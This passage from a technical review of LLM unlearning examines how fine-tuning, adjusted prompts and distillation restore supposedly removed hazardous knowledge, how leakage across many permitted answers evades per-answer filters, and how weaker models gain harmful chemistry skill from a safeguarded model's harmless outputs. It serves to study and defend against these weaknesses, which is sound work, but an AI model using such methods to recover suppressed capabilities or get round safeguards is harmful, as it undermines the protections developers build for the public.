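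Dang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on biology text restored knowledge of computer security, and vice versa. Subject matter and sentence form don't easily explain this result, since biology papers and GitHub pages have little in common in content or style. The researchers had unlearned both subjects together, in the same few layers, so training that undid the change for one may have undone it for the other. If so, what harmless data can restore depends partly on how a developer carried out the unlearning, and a relearn set that fails against one method could succeed against another.

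No published study has yet compared these explanations. Such a study would need to take an unlearned model of each kind and fine-tune it separately, for equal numbers of steps, on general instructions, on text like its retain set, and on text that shares only the form or only the subject of the unlearned material. Until then, one study's finding that Wikipedia articles failed to restore knowledge is weak evidence that unrelated data are safe. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which general-purpose data did restore biosecurity knowledge to models unlearned on WMDP's biology papers.

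## How to tell recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge

The control model in Yoon and colleagues' experiment showed that their unlearned model had recovered author names rather than learned them. Researchers rarely have such a control for real hazardous knowledge, unless someone has trained a model on filtered data, so they need other ways to find out where a model's answers came from.

### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

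Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, take facts that a model has supposedly forgotten and that cannot be inferred from one another, fine-tune the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their dates. Learning that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 does not help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If an unlearned model trained on hundreds of other dates then picks the right year for events like the king's accession far more often than chance, those years must still have been in its weights. The training can bring them back because unlearning tends to suppress all the facts through the same changes to the model.

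The test follows from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model and U the unlearning process. U has removed the answer if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If unlearning had completely removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had it been founded in 1949 instead. Nobody can directly measure how much information about the facts remains in a large model's weights, but high accuracy on the held-out facts implies that the amount is well above zero.

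Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set. Many WMDP questions draw on the same information, so they cut its 3,260 biology and computer security questions to 785. They fine-tuned on 628 of these and tested on the other 157. Unlearning had reduced the models' accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. After fine-tuning, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining.

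The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, since the model also learned TOFU's names by fine-tuning, and they returned after gradient ascent. The birthday result also depended on the version of the dataset. The test did recover the information with an earlier version, in which a few names appeared twice with different birthdays.

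A failure to recover facts does not prove that they are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not bring back the others. To see whether the test works in a difficult case, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to a model by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

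The 88% figure applies to methods from 2024, and researchers have since used the same test to develop stronger ones. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 30 times the robustness of earlier methods on computer security questions, after 100 passes through the retraining facts. *RepSelect* (2026) retrains on half the questions instead of four fifths, and measures the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. These differences make results hard to compare, even between papers that cite the same test.

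### Recovery as a share of what was lost

The natural question is how much of the lost accuracy came back. If A₀ is accuracy before unlearning, A₁ accuracy after it and A₂ accuracy after fine-tuning, the recovery fraction is:

R = (A₂ − A₁) / (A₀ − A₁)

Suppose a model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% after it and 62% after fine-tuning. It lost 40 points and regained 32, so R is 80%. A control model that never had the knowledge gets the same fine-tuning and rises from 30% to 33%, which is 7.5% of the 40-point gap. New learning therefore explains only a small part of the unlearned model's gain.

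Papers on unlearning often report a different measure under a similar name. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses the difference A₂ − A₁. The table applies all three measures to the invented example, assuming the original model would still score 70% after retraining.

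| Model | Recovery fraction | Deeb and Roger's ratio | Simple difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, 30% to 62% | 80% | 89% | 32 points |
| Control model, 30% to 33% | 7.5% | 47% | 3 points |

A model that knows almost nothing still has a ratio of 47%, because guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. A rate of 88% therefore means that accuracy returned to near its original level, not that the model recovered 88% of the lost accuracy. For the same reason, the rates below 35% for invented birthdays may be little better than guessing.

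The simple difference, however, favors weak unlearning. If a method lowered accuracy only to 45% and retraining raised it to the same 62%, the difference would be 17 points, and the method would look more robust than the one in the example. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where they have reached nearly the same accuracy on the forget set.

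The recovery fraction is unreliable when unlearning has removed little. If accuracy fell by four points, a two-point fluctuation would count as 50% recovery. With 157 test questions, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about eight points, so the control's three-point rise might be noise.

### What a control has to rule out

Held-out facts are useful only if a model can't infer them from the retraining facts. Deeb and Roger checked this by running the birthday training on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

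Other datasets fail this check. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and tested Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly improved the model's accuracy on others, even though it had no knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors to recover. The researchers attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the dataset. For example, correct answers in generated questions might tend to be longer than wrong ones, and a model could learn to pick longer answers without knowing anything about the fictional authors.

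The best control is a model trained from the start without the forget set. It should get the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model, for the same number of steps, since unequal training was one of the problems in the dispute over BLUR. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls comparison with such a model the gold standard, but retraining is usually too expensive. The control is easier to make for facts that a model learned in a short fine-tuning phase, but these may respond to unlearning differently from facts learned in pretraining.

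Even without a control, new learning can be a poor explanation when the fine-tuning set is very small. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. Five samples could hardly contain the answers to over a thousand questions.

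Training may also have repaired the model's general ability, which can raise scores on every subject. This is harder to rule out, but comparing forgotten facts with retained facts of the same kind helps, as it did with Klochkov's news articles.

Answer format can produce a similar illusion. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), an RMU model answered only 37% of WMDP's biology questions in the right format. It scored 14% on its written answers but 30% when the researchers read its choice from its output probabilities. Fine-tuning that only taught the model to reply with a single letter could therefore roughly double its written score. To rule this out, researchers can score the model both ways, or fine-tune it on same-format questions about an unrelated subject.

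### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. The ideal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, in which the model permanently loses the targeted knowledge and keeps everything else.

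In one experiment, Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, received a series of 100 requests to unlearn arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. The unlearning used gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each update. The model was then fine-tuned on the forget set, where its accuracy had been 78.9% at the start.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
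|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models had also collapsed on the retain set, so their scores after unlearning would have given little idea of which could recover. The internal measurements distinguished them better. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most. Xu and colleagues take the two main directions in each layer of the original model, and compute how far the average activation has moved along them:

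D = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ⁰‖

Here L is the number of layers, and pᵢ⁰ and pᵢ are the average positions in layer i before and after the change. They also check whether the main direction has turned, and use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to check whether inputs that produced similar activations still do. A fourth measure, Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. After mild unlearning, relearning mostly returned these measures to their original values, but after the most aggressive unlearning it did not.

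The PCA distance has no general threshold above which unlearning is irreversible. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one run of gradient ascent had a distance of 2.56, and accuracy then recovered to 77.2%. A run of NPO at a higher learning rate had a smaller distance, 1.26, but accuracy recovered only to 43.6%. The measure seems useful for comparing runs of one method on one model. Xu and colleagues limit their claim about prediction to a fixed relearning procedure.

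Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that a large internal change does not prove removal either. After applying RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, they measured changes in Fisher information on three kinds of text. The change was 7.05% on the hazardous material and 6.04% on text covering knowledge from the same fields that the model was supposed to keep, but only 0.24% on Wikipedia articles. Comparing the hazardous text only with Wikipedia would have made the change look much better targeted than it was.

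Some of Xu and colleagues' models were more accurate after relearning on the forget set than before unlearning, with accuracy as high as 83.8% compared with 78.9%. The researchers suggest that unlearning and then relearning may improve a model's representations, but extra training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

The researchers' experiment with other data is more informative. After unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the forget set to zero, they fine-tuned it on different amounts of data. The amounts are given here as a share of the forget set's size.

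| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated data restored 83% of the lost accuracy, so the model had not lost most of what it needed for the task. But a model whose accuracy has fallen to zero has lost its general language ability as well as its memory of particular abstracts. If accuracy means predicting the text correctly, any competent model could predict much of an abstract it had never read. So some of the 65.7% probably comes from general language ability, and measuring how much would require a model trained without these documents.

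Xu and colleagues describe one case of forgetting as "seemingly irreversible" and non-catastrophic. It combined gradient ascent with training on retained text and changed only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%, a recovery fraction of 7%. The term "non-catastrophic" understates the damage, since accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14.1 points. The researchers used only retained or unrelated text for relearning in this case, whereas in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. A finding of irreversibility applies only to the kinds and amounts of training tested.

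### Recovery without changing the weights

If an unlearned model gives the right answer after a change to the prompt alone, no training has taken place that could have taught it the fact. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured this kind of recovery for six unlearning methods and three models. They began by estimating how much each token in a question contributed to the answer:

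C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y)

LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so C is large when removing token xᵢ makes the answer much less likely. On questions about news articles, models relied on largely the same words as before unlearning in 69.6% of cases for retained answers and 35.4% for forgotten ones. The difference was much smaller on WMDP, where the figures were 24.3% and 18.0%.

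The researchers then drew the model's attention back to the words that had mattered in the original model. Their recovery rate, which differs from the recovery fraction, is the share of forgotten questions that the model answers correctly again. The recovery rate averaged 51.2% for the news articles, 30.7% for the Harry Potter books and 54.4% for WMDP's biology questions. Stronger unlearning could reduce recovery but also produced more irrelevant or nonsensical answers, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

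The WMDP figure is the least convincing because the researchers tried different versions of each prompt, and a model that guessed independently three times would get at least one right answer on 58% of four-option questions. Lucky guesses are less likely when a model has to write out an answer, so the results for news and books are better evidence of latent knowledge. That evidence would be stronger with a control model that had never seen the articles or books. Although the researchers did no training, their prompts contained a little outside information, because they used the original model to choose which words to emphasise.

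Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt optimised by computer can carry about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers obtained with such prompts in an earlier WMDP study amount to about 1,430 bits. The prompts could therefore have held the answers, but the estimate doesn't show that they did. In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that had memorised WMDP's biology questions, then used the prompt with the ordinary model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the gain could not be a reversal of it. Feng and colleagues think the prompt injected knowledge, though it may also have helped a small model make better use of what it knew.

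If prompts fail to recover knowledge from a model, that is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Xu and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on their collapsed Yi-6B model, and accuracy never rose above 0.03%. But the same model reached 65.7% after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

### What each kind of score can establish

| Score | What a rise after fine-tuning can establish | What it leaves open |
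|---|---|---|
| Compliance judge | The model is more willing to answer | Whether the answers are correct |
| Multiple-choice score | The model is better at picking correct answers | Whether it recovered or learned the facts, and whether it can use them unprompted |
| Expert-graded answer | The model produces more accurate or useful answers | Whether the cause is willingness, recovery or new learning |

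A model's multiple-choice score can rise without much improvement in what it writes. Feng and colleagues found that an optimised prompt brought an unlearned model almost back to its original accuracy when they measured its answers by the probabilities it gave each letter. The same kind of prompt barely helped when the model had to generate text. To find out whether someone could get usable information out of a model, a developer therefore has to examine its written answers.

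Judging those answers takes someone who knows the subject, or a grading procedure that experts have checked. Absolute scores can vary between graders, so some researchers instead have each response compared with reference answers of known quality. Even an accurate grade measures only what the model writes. A virologist would give a refusal no marks, however much virology the model has learned, so grades before and after fine-tuning can differ enormously when the only change is how often the model refuses. Adding a multiple-choice test scored from the probabilities the model assigns to each option would help reveal this, because that score should stay about the same.

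## What a second model gains from a safeguarded model's harmless answers

An unlearned model can recover only what its weights still store, but a model trained on a stronger model's answers can also learn things it never knew. The stronger model's safeguards may do little to prevent this because they check answers one at a time. An output filter blocks or allows each response, but it doesn't limit what a person or another model can learn from ten thousand allowed responses.

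### Leakage through permitted answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Suppose someone wants the answer to a forbidden question but asks a model only permitted ones. Let p₀ be the probability they assign to the correct answer before asking, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is:

IIL = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

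The measure is zero if the permitted answers don't change the person's belief. The factor p₁ keeps it small for someone who still knows almost nothing afterwards. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives a value of about 0.02, and a rise from 10% to 90% gives about 2.0, although the probability grows ninefold in both cases.

Small leaks accumulate. Suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers, and the person starts by guessing. Each permitted answer is a faint hint that multiplies the odds of the correct option by 1.4.

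| Permitted answers read | Probability of the correct option | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.17 |

A reviewer who saw any one of the ten answers alone would have little reason to block it. In experiments with WMDP questions, Glukhov and colleagues found that a handful of answers could make another model much more confident in the correct option, even though a safety filter checked every exchange and flagged few of them.

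Privacy researchers met this problem earlier. Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous, because a few ordinary facts about a person can identify them when combined with information from elsewhere. Differential privacy, the best-known remedy, adds random noise to each released answer so that no individual's data can affect it much. The limits on each person's effect on single answers then add up to a limit on their effect on all the answers together.

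Glukhov and colleagues derive a similar limit for language models. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, whatever the reader already believes, then k independent answers leak at most k · ε on average. (A particular run of answers, like the one in the table, can leak more than the average.) To illustrate how a developer could enforce such a limit, they describe a model that gives its real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise:

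t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak on average)

This mechanism can withhold most answers from honest users. Suppose a developer wants to keep total leakage below 0.1 over 1,000 answers, so ε is 0.0001, and the worst single answer would leak 0.01. Then t is 0.01, and honest users get an empty reply 99 times out of 100. More sophisticated mechanisms might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism with a leakage limit also restricts what honest users can learn about questions close to the forbidden one.

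No developer could apply these formulas directly, since that would require a list of every forbidden question and a good idea of what each user already believes. But the formulas show why checking each answer separately gives no guarantee about the collection as a whole. Measuring how much a real collection teaches requires experiments.

### What safe completions gain and risk

Safe-completion training teaches a model to say more than a refusal would. To measure the effect on safety, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one taught to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT.

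In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risk, the judge model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

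Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

A response can be more helpful without leaking more. On the four-point helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scores 1, a response with safety education but no direct help scores 2, and a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point in the controlled pair, but much of that increase could have come from warnings and suggestions of legal alternatives. A model trained to give safe completions can also leak less than one trained to refuse, as happened with the pyrotechnics request, because a refusal-trained model may answer in full if it misses the danger.

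The total effect on leakage therefore depends on how often overviews replace refusals and how often they replace complete answers. Yuan and colleagues graded each response separately, both for the training reward and in the evaluation, so their results can't show the total effect. Nobody appears to have trained a student model on thousands of safe completions and compared it with one trained on refusals.

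A safeguarded model's full answers to harmless questions carry the most information for a student model. Refusal training and safe-completion training both leave the safeguarded model free to give these answers, so the choice between them may not be the most important one for the student.

### How much a student improves

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, fine-tuned four weaker open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on a safeguarded model's harmless chemistry answers, then tested them on eight harmful chemistry tasks. The main safeguarded model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. The open models already complied with harmful requests before the training, so greater willingness could not explain an improvement. The researchers also removed training material that a judge model rated as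 potentially useful for weapons.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the student's score before fine-tuning, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of a stronger model answering without its safeguards. If W is 1.0, F is 1.8 and S is 3.0, the student has gained 0.8 of the 2.0-point gap, so the PGR is 40%.

PGR compares the student with a stronger model, whereas the recovery fraction used in unlearning compares a model with an earlier version of itself. The student therefore need not have lost anything, despite the word "recovered". Both measures are unstable when the gap is small. If the stronger model had scored only 1.5 in the example, the same gain of 0.8 would have counted as 160%.

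The table shows the average PGR over the eight tasks. In every row, the stronger model in the formula is Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Student | Training data | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A different set of harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
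| Llama 3.3 70B | Openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

In one control, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained each student on a similar amount of text it had written itself. In another, they used school and undergraduate chemistry textbooks. The students improved only slightly or got worse. The first control is more convincing because it kept the question-and-answer format and changed the source of the answers. The textbook control also changed the format, since the students learned to predict passages of ordinary prose. It is also weak evidence about specialist literature, which is public too and far more detailed than the textbooks.

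Successive models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were better teachers with the same harmless subject matter. The Claude 4 Opus result deserves some caution because the average includes one task on which the student apparently reached about 180%, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own score. Without that task, the average would be about 56%, which is still a large increase over 38.8% with the same student model.

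Judging by the comparison with openly harmful data, the teacher's safeguards reduced the average PGR by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%. With the harmless set that produced 38.8%, the reduction would be only about a quarter. But the researchers had removed from the harmful data every example that mentioned a substance in the test tasks. A student trained on answers to the test tasks themselves would probably have scored above 50.9%, so the safeguards may have achieved more than this comparison suggests.

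The student's gain depended heavily on the subject of its training data. With the same teacher and student, average PGR fell from 33.7% for the closest subject to 7.4% for one of the more distant ones. Standard errors of three to five points make the order of the lower scores uncertain, but the overall fall is clear. The answers on distant subjects had a similar length and format, so learning to write like Claude can't have been the main cause of the improvement.

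### Grading answers against references

These percentages depend on how the responses are graded. An earlier method, which Kaunismaa and colleagues also used, counts the technical keywords from a prepared list that appear in a response. A response can include all the right terms and still put the steps in an impossible order. By this measure, the 70-billion-parameter student recovered 61.5% of the gap rather than 38.8%. One reason may be that the keyword lists came from another Claude model's answers, so a student trained on Claude's answers would pick up the vocabulary even if it didn't understand the chemistry.

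Their alternative is anchored comparison grading. Strong models answering without safeguards first write several reference answers, called anchors, for each task. Another model identifies three or four subgoals that the anchors share. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares the tested response with each anchor on each subgoal, looking at accuracy, detail and whether the steps fit together. The average difference becomes a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the response is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be correct, because they are only a fixed point of comparison.

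Kaunismaa and colleagues checked both methods in three ways. Experts chose the better response in 120 pairs covering four of the eight tasks. The researchers also had a model plant realistic mistakes in good responses to see whether the scores would fall. Finally, they graded expert-vetted, published procedures for harmless chemistry alongside Claude's attempts at the same procedures.

| Check | Anchored comparison | Keyword count |
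|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Published procedures | 4.6 | About 40% of keywords |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's versions | 2.6 | 82% of keywords |

Anchored comparison is clearly better, but its 88% agreement with the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing the longer response agreed with them 72% of the time. Many of the choices were also easy because the pairs came from models of very different ability. Two similar student models are harder to tell apart. The experts also saw no responses from half of the tasks.

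The missed mistakes matter more, because nearly half of them had no effect on the score, and one wrong solvent or temperature can ruin a chemical procedure. A student could therefore score well with instructions that would fail. Longer answers could also earn more credit for detail, so Kaunismaa and colleagues kept response lengths similar in nearly all their experiments. Some of the anchors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main teacher, so the scoring might favour students that had learned to organise answers the way their teacher does.

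The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that the students' written answers improved, and that better teachers helped more. They do not establish that a person following those answers would succeed, because nobody carried out the instructions.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

Progressive misalignment changes a model's willingness to answer without giving it new knowledge. The students here were willing from the start and gained the ability to give better answers. This ability did not come from their own outputs, since a model trained on thousands of its own answers gets only what it could already produce, including its errors. A stronger teacher's answers can contain reactions the student had never learned and correct reasoning where the student's was wrong.

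This is the clearest case so far of safe outputs adding something to a model, though it is less clear what they add. The training data contained no hazardous procedures, so a student that gave accurate details of one must have retained them from pretraining or inferred them. A student might learn general methods from the teacher that help it make better use of specialised facts it already had.

Kaunismaa and colleagues call the process elicitation, which suggests drawing out what a student already has, but they also say that it transfers the teacher's scientific capabilities. The strong effect of subject matter fits either account. Multiple-choice tests before and after fine-tuning could help distinguish between them. If the students' scores on specialised facts stayed the same while their written answers improved, better use of existing knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

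A stronger model's harmless answers may teach a student only general methods, or they may also teach it enough to reconstruct hazardous facts. The difference may not matter much to someone assessing the risk, since the student is more capable either way, but it matters more for unlearning. Suppose a developer removes hazardous facts from an open model, and someone then trains it on such answers. If the removal was thorough and the answers teach only general methods, the model would still lack the facts it needs, but removal offers less protection if the model learns enough to reconstruct them. No experiment described here has combined an unlearned student with a stronger teacher.

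Neither account requires anything hidden in the text, unlike the experiments in which students pick up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data.

### Vetting users

One response, raised by Kaunismaa and colleagues, is to give only approved users access to the most sensitive scientific help. This is more practical because transfer falls steeply as subjects get further from the hazard, so a developer could restrict the nearest subjects and leave most others open. Vetting also eases the trade-off that Glukhov's group describes, since a chemist who proves her identity could get full answers that a model treating everyone alike would have to withhold. But the restricted material would still include a lot of ordinary science, and students and small firms may struggle to get approval.

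Vetting also depends on reliable identity checks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that such users most often exploited. This makes fraud harder, but it does not restrict sensitive chemistry to verified chemists.

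### Detecting bulk collection

A provider can also look for signs that someone is gathering training data. This addresses the weakness of output filters because it examines answers together as well as individually. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts may indicate that someone is gathering training data. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns.

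By October, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. These are the company's own figures. A Reuters report, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, says the reduction refers to reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, so the figures do not cover everything a student model could learn from. The report also gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic told customers and the public that the measures had also cost it money, and The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that it had turned away significant revenue.

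OpenAI has also focused on reasoning. Its November 2026 paper *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

The students in the chemistry experiments improved by training on ordinary answers, without access to hidden reasoning, which is also valuable training data. OpenAI warns that a second model trained on many harmless coding and security outputs may learn skills that also apply to attacks. Its internal study compared a student that saw the teacher's exact reasoning with one that saw only what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first student usually did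 better after initial fine-tuning. After further training, the second student did better except when both had the largest amount of computation tested. OpenAI still thinks that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive skills, but the results give little reason to expect that it would stop students from learning from visible answers.

Small collections are also hard to detect. The smallest of the three campaigns in Anthropic's February account involved over 150,000 exchanges, while the chemistry students learned from only thousands of answers. A detector designed to catch large-scale copying might miss the smaller collection, and one sensitive enough to catch it would flag more legitimate customers. Some collectors leave no unusual traffic because they buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier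 AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Cooperation between providers helps with collectors who spread their requests over several companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies share information about suspected campaigns through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

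Providers could instead make their outputs less useful for training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, lowered student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% by rewording the teacher model's reasoning, while keeping the teacher's answers correct. But Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found on mathematics benchmarks that defences of this general kind look much weaker when the student concentrates on the most useful examples. They also report that rewriting can make the reasoning significantly worse for human readers.

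### Testing open models before release

The developer of an open model could measure how much the model improves after training on a stronger model's harmless answers, and take the result into account before publishing the weights. An ordinary safety test would miss this improvement because it examines the model without that further training. The Tribune reports that in October, Anthropic cited a US government assessment that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was the most capable open-weight model to date at cyber tasks. That assessment doesn't show how much more capable the model could become with further training.

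The result also goes out of date. A developer who had tested Llama 3.3 70B with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have greatly underestimated what it could gain from Claude 4 Opus, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore say that tests before release should allow for future improvements in frontier models. A developer would have to forecast how good another company's models will become and leave a safety margin without knowing how large it needs to be.

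## What passes from teacher to student in distillation

A student model can learn whatever a stronger teacher's answers contain. It is less clear whether it can also learn things the answers do not contain, such as knowledge the teacher's developer tried to remove, and the experimental results seem to conflict. In some experiments, a new model trained on the outputs of a teacher that had undergone unlearning gained the teacher's useful abilities but not the suppressed ones. In others, students acquired a teacher's preferences, habits and even skills from text unrelated to those traits.

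### Copying a model that never had the knowledge

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an oracle, a model with the same design that was trained only on the English half, to serve as the best target an unlearning method could have. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the oracle's token probabilities on both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly identical.

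The bilingual model had now unlearned Korean perfectly, judging by its outputs. But when the researchers fine-tuned it and the oracle on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and trained on the same oracle's outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The pattern was the same for arithmetic, where the goal was to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

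Any of these models would eventually learn some Korean from the relearning data, which were in Korean, so the evidence is how quickly each one learned it. The oracle had no Korean ability to pass on, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from its own weights.

Developers don't have an oracle to distill, so the researchers also used unlearned models as teachers. They made these teachers with RMU, with gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and with MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. Students that started from random weights relearned the removed capabilities much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

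The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. A student may therefore be less robust if unlearning worked poorly on its teacher.

### UNDO

Training a new model from random weights is expensive. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is a cheaper version in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

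1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage all the copy's weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's token probabilities, until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage in the second step follows a formula:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

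N is a set of random weights like those of a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.80 paired with a random value of 0.50 becomes 0.4 · 0.80 + 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.50 = 0.35. If α is 0, the copy is undamaged. If α and β are both 1, it is a new model with random weights.

To measure what the extra computation buys, Lee, Foote and colleagues place each model on a scale between plain unlearning and retraining on filtered data:

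Robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

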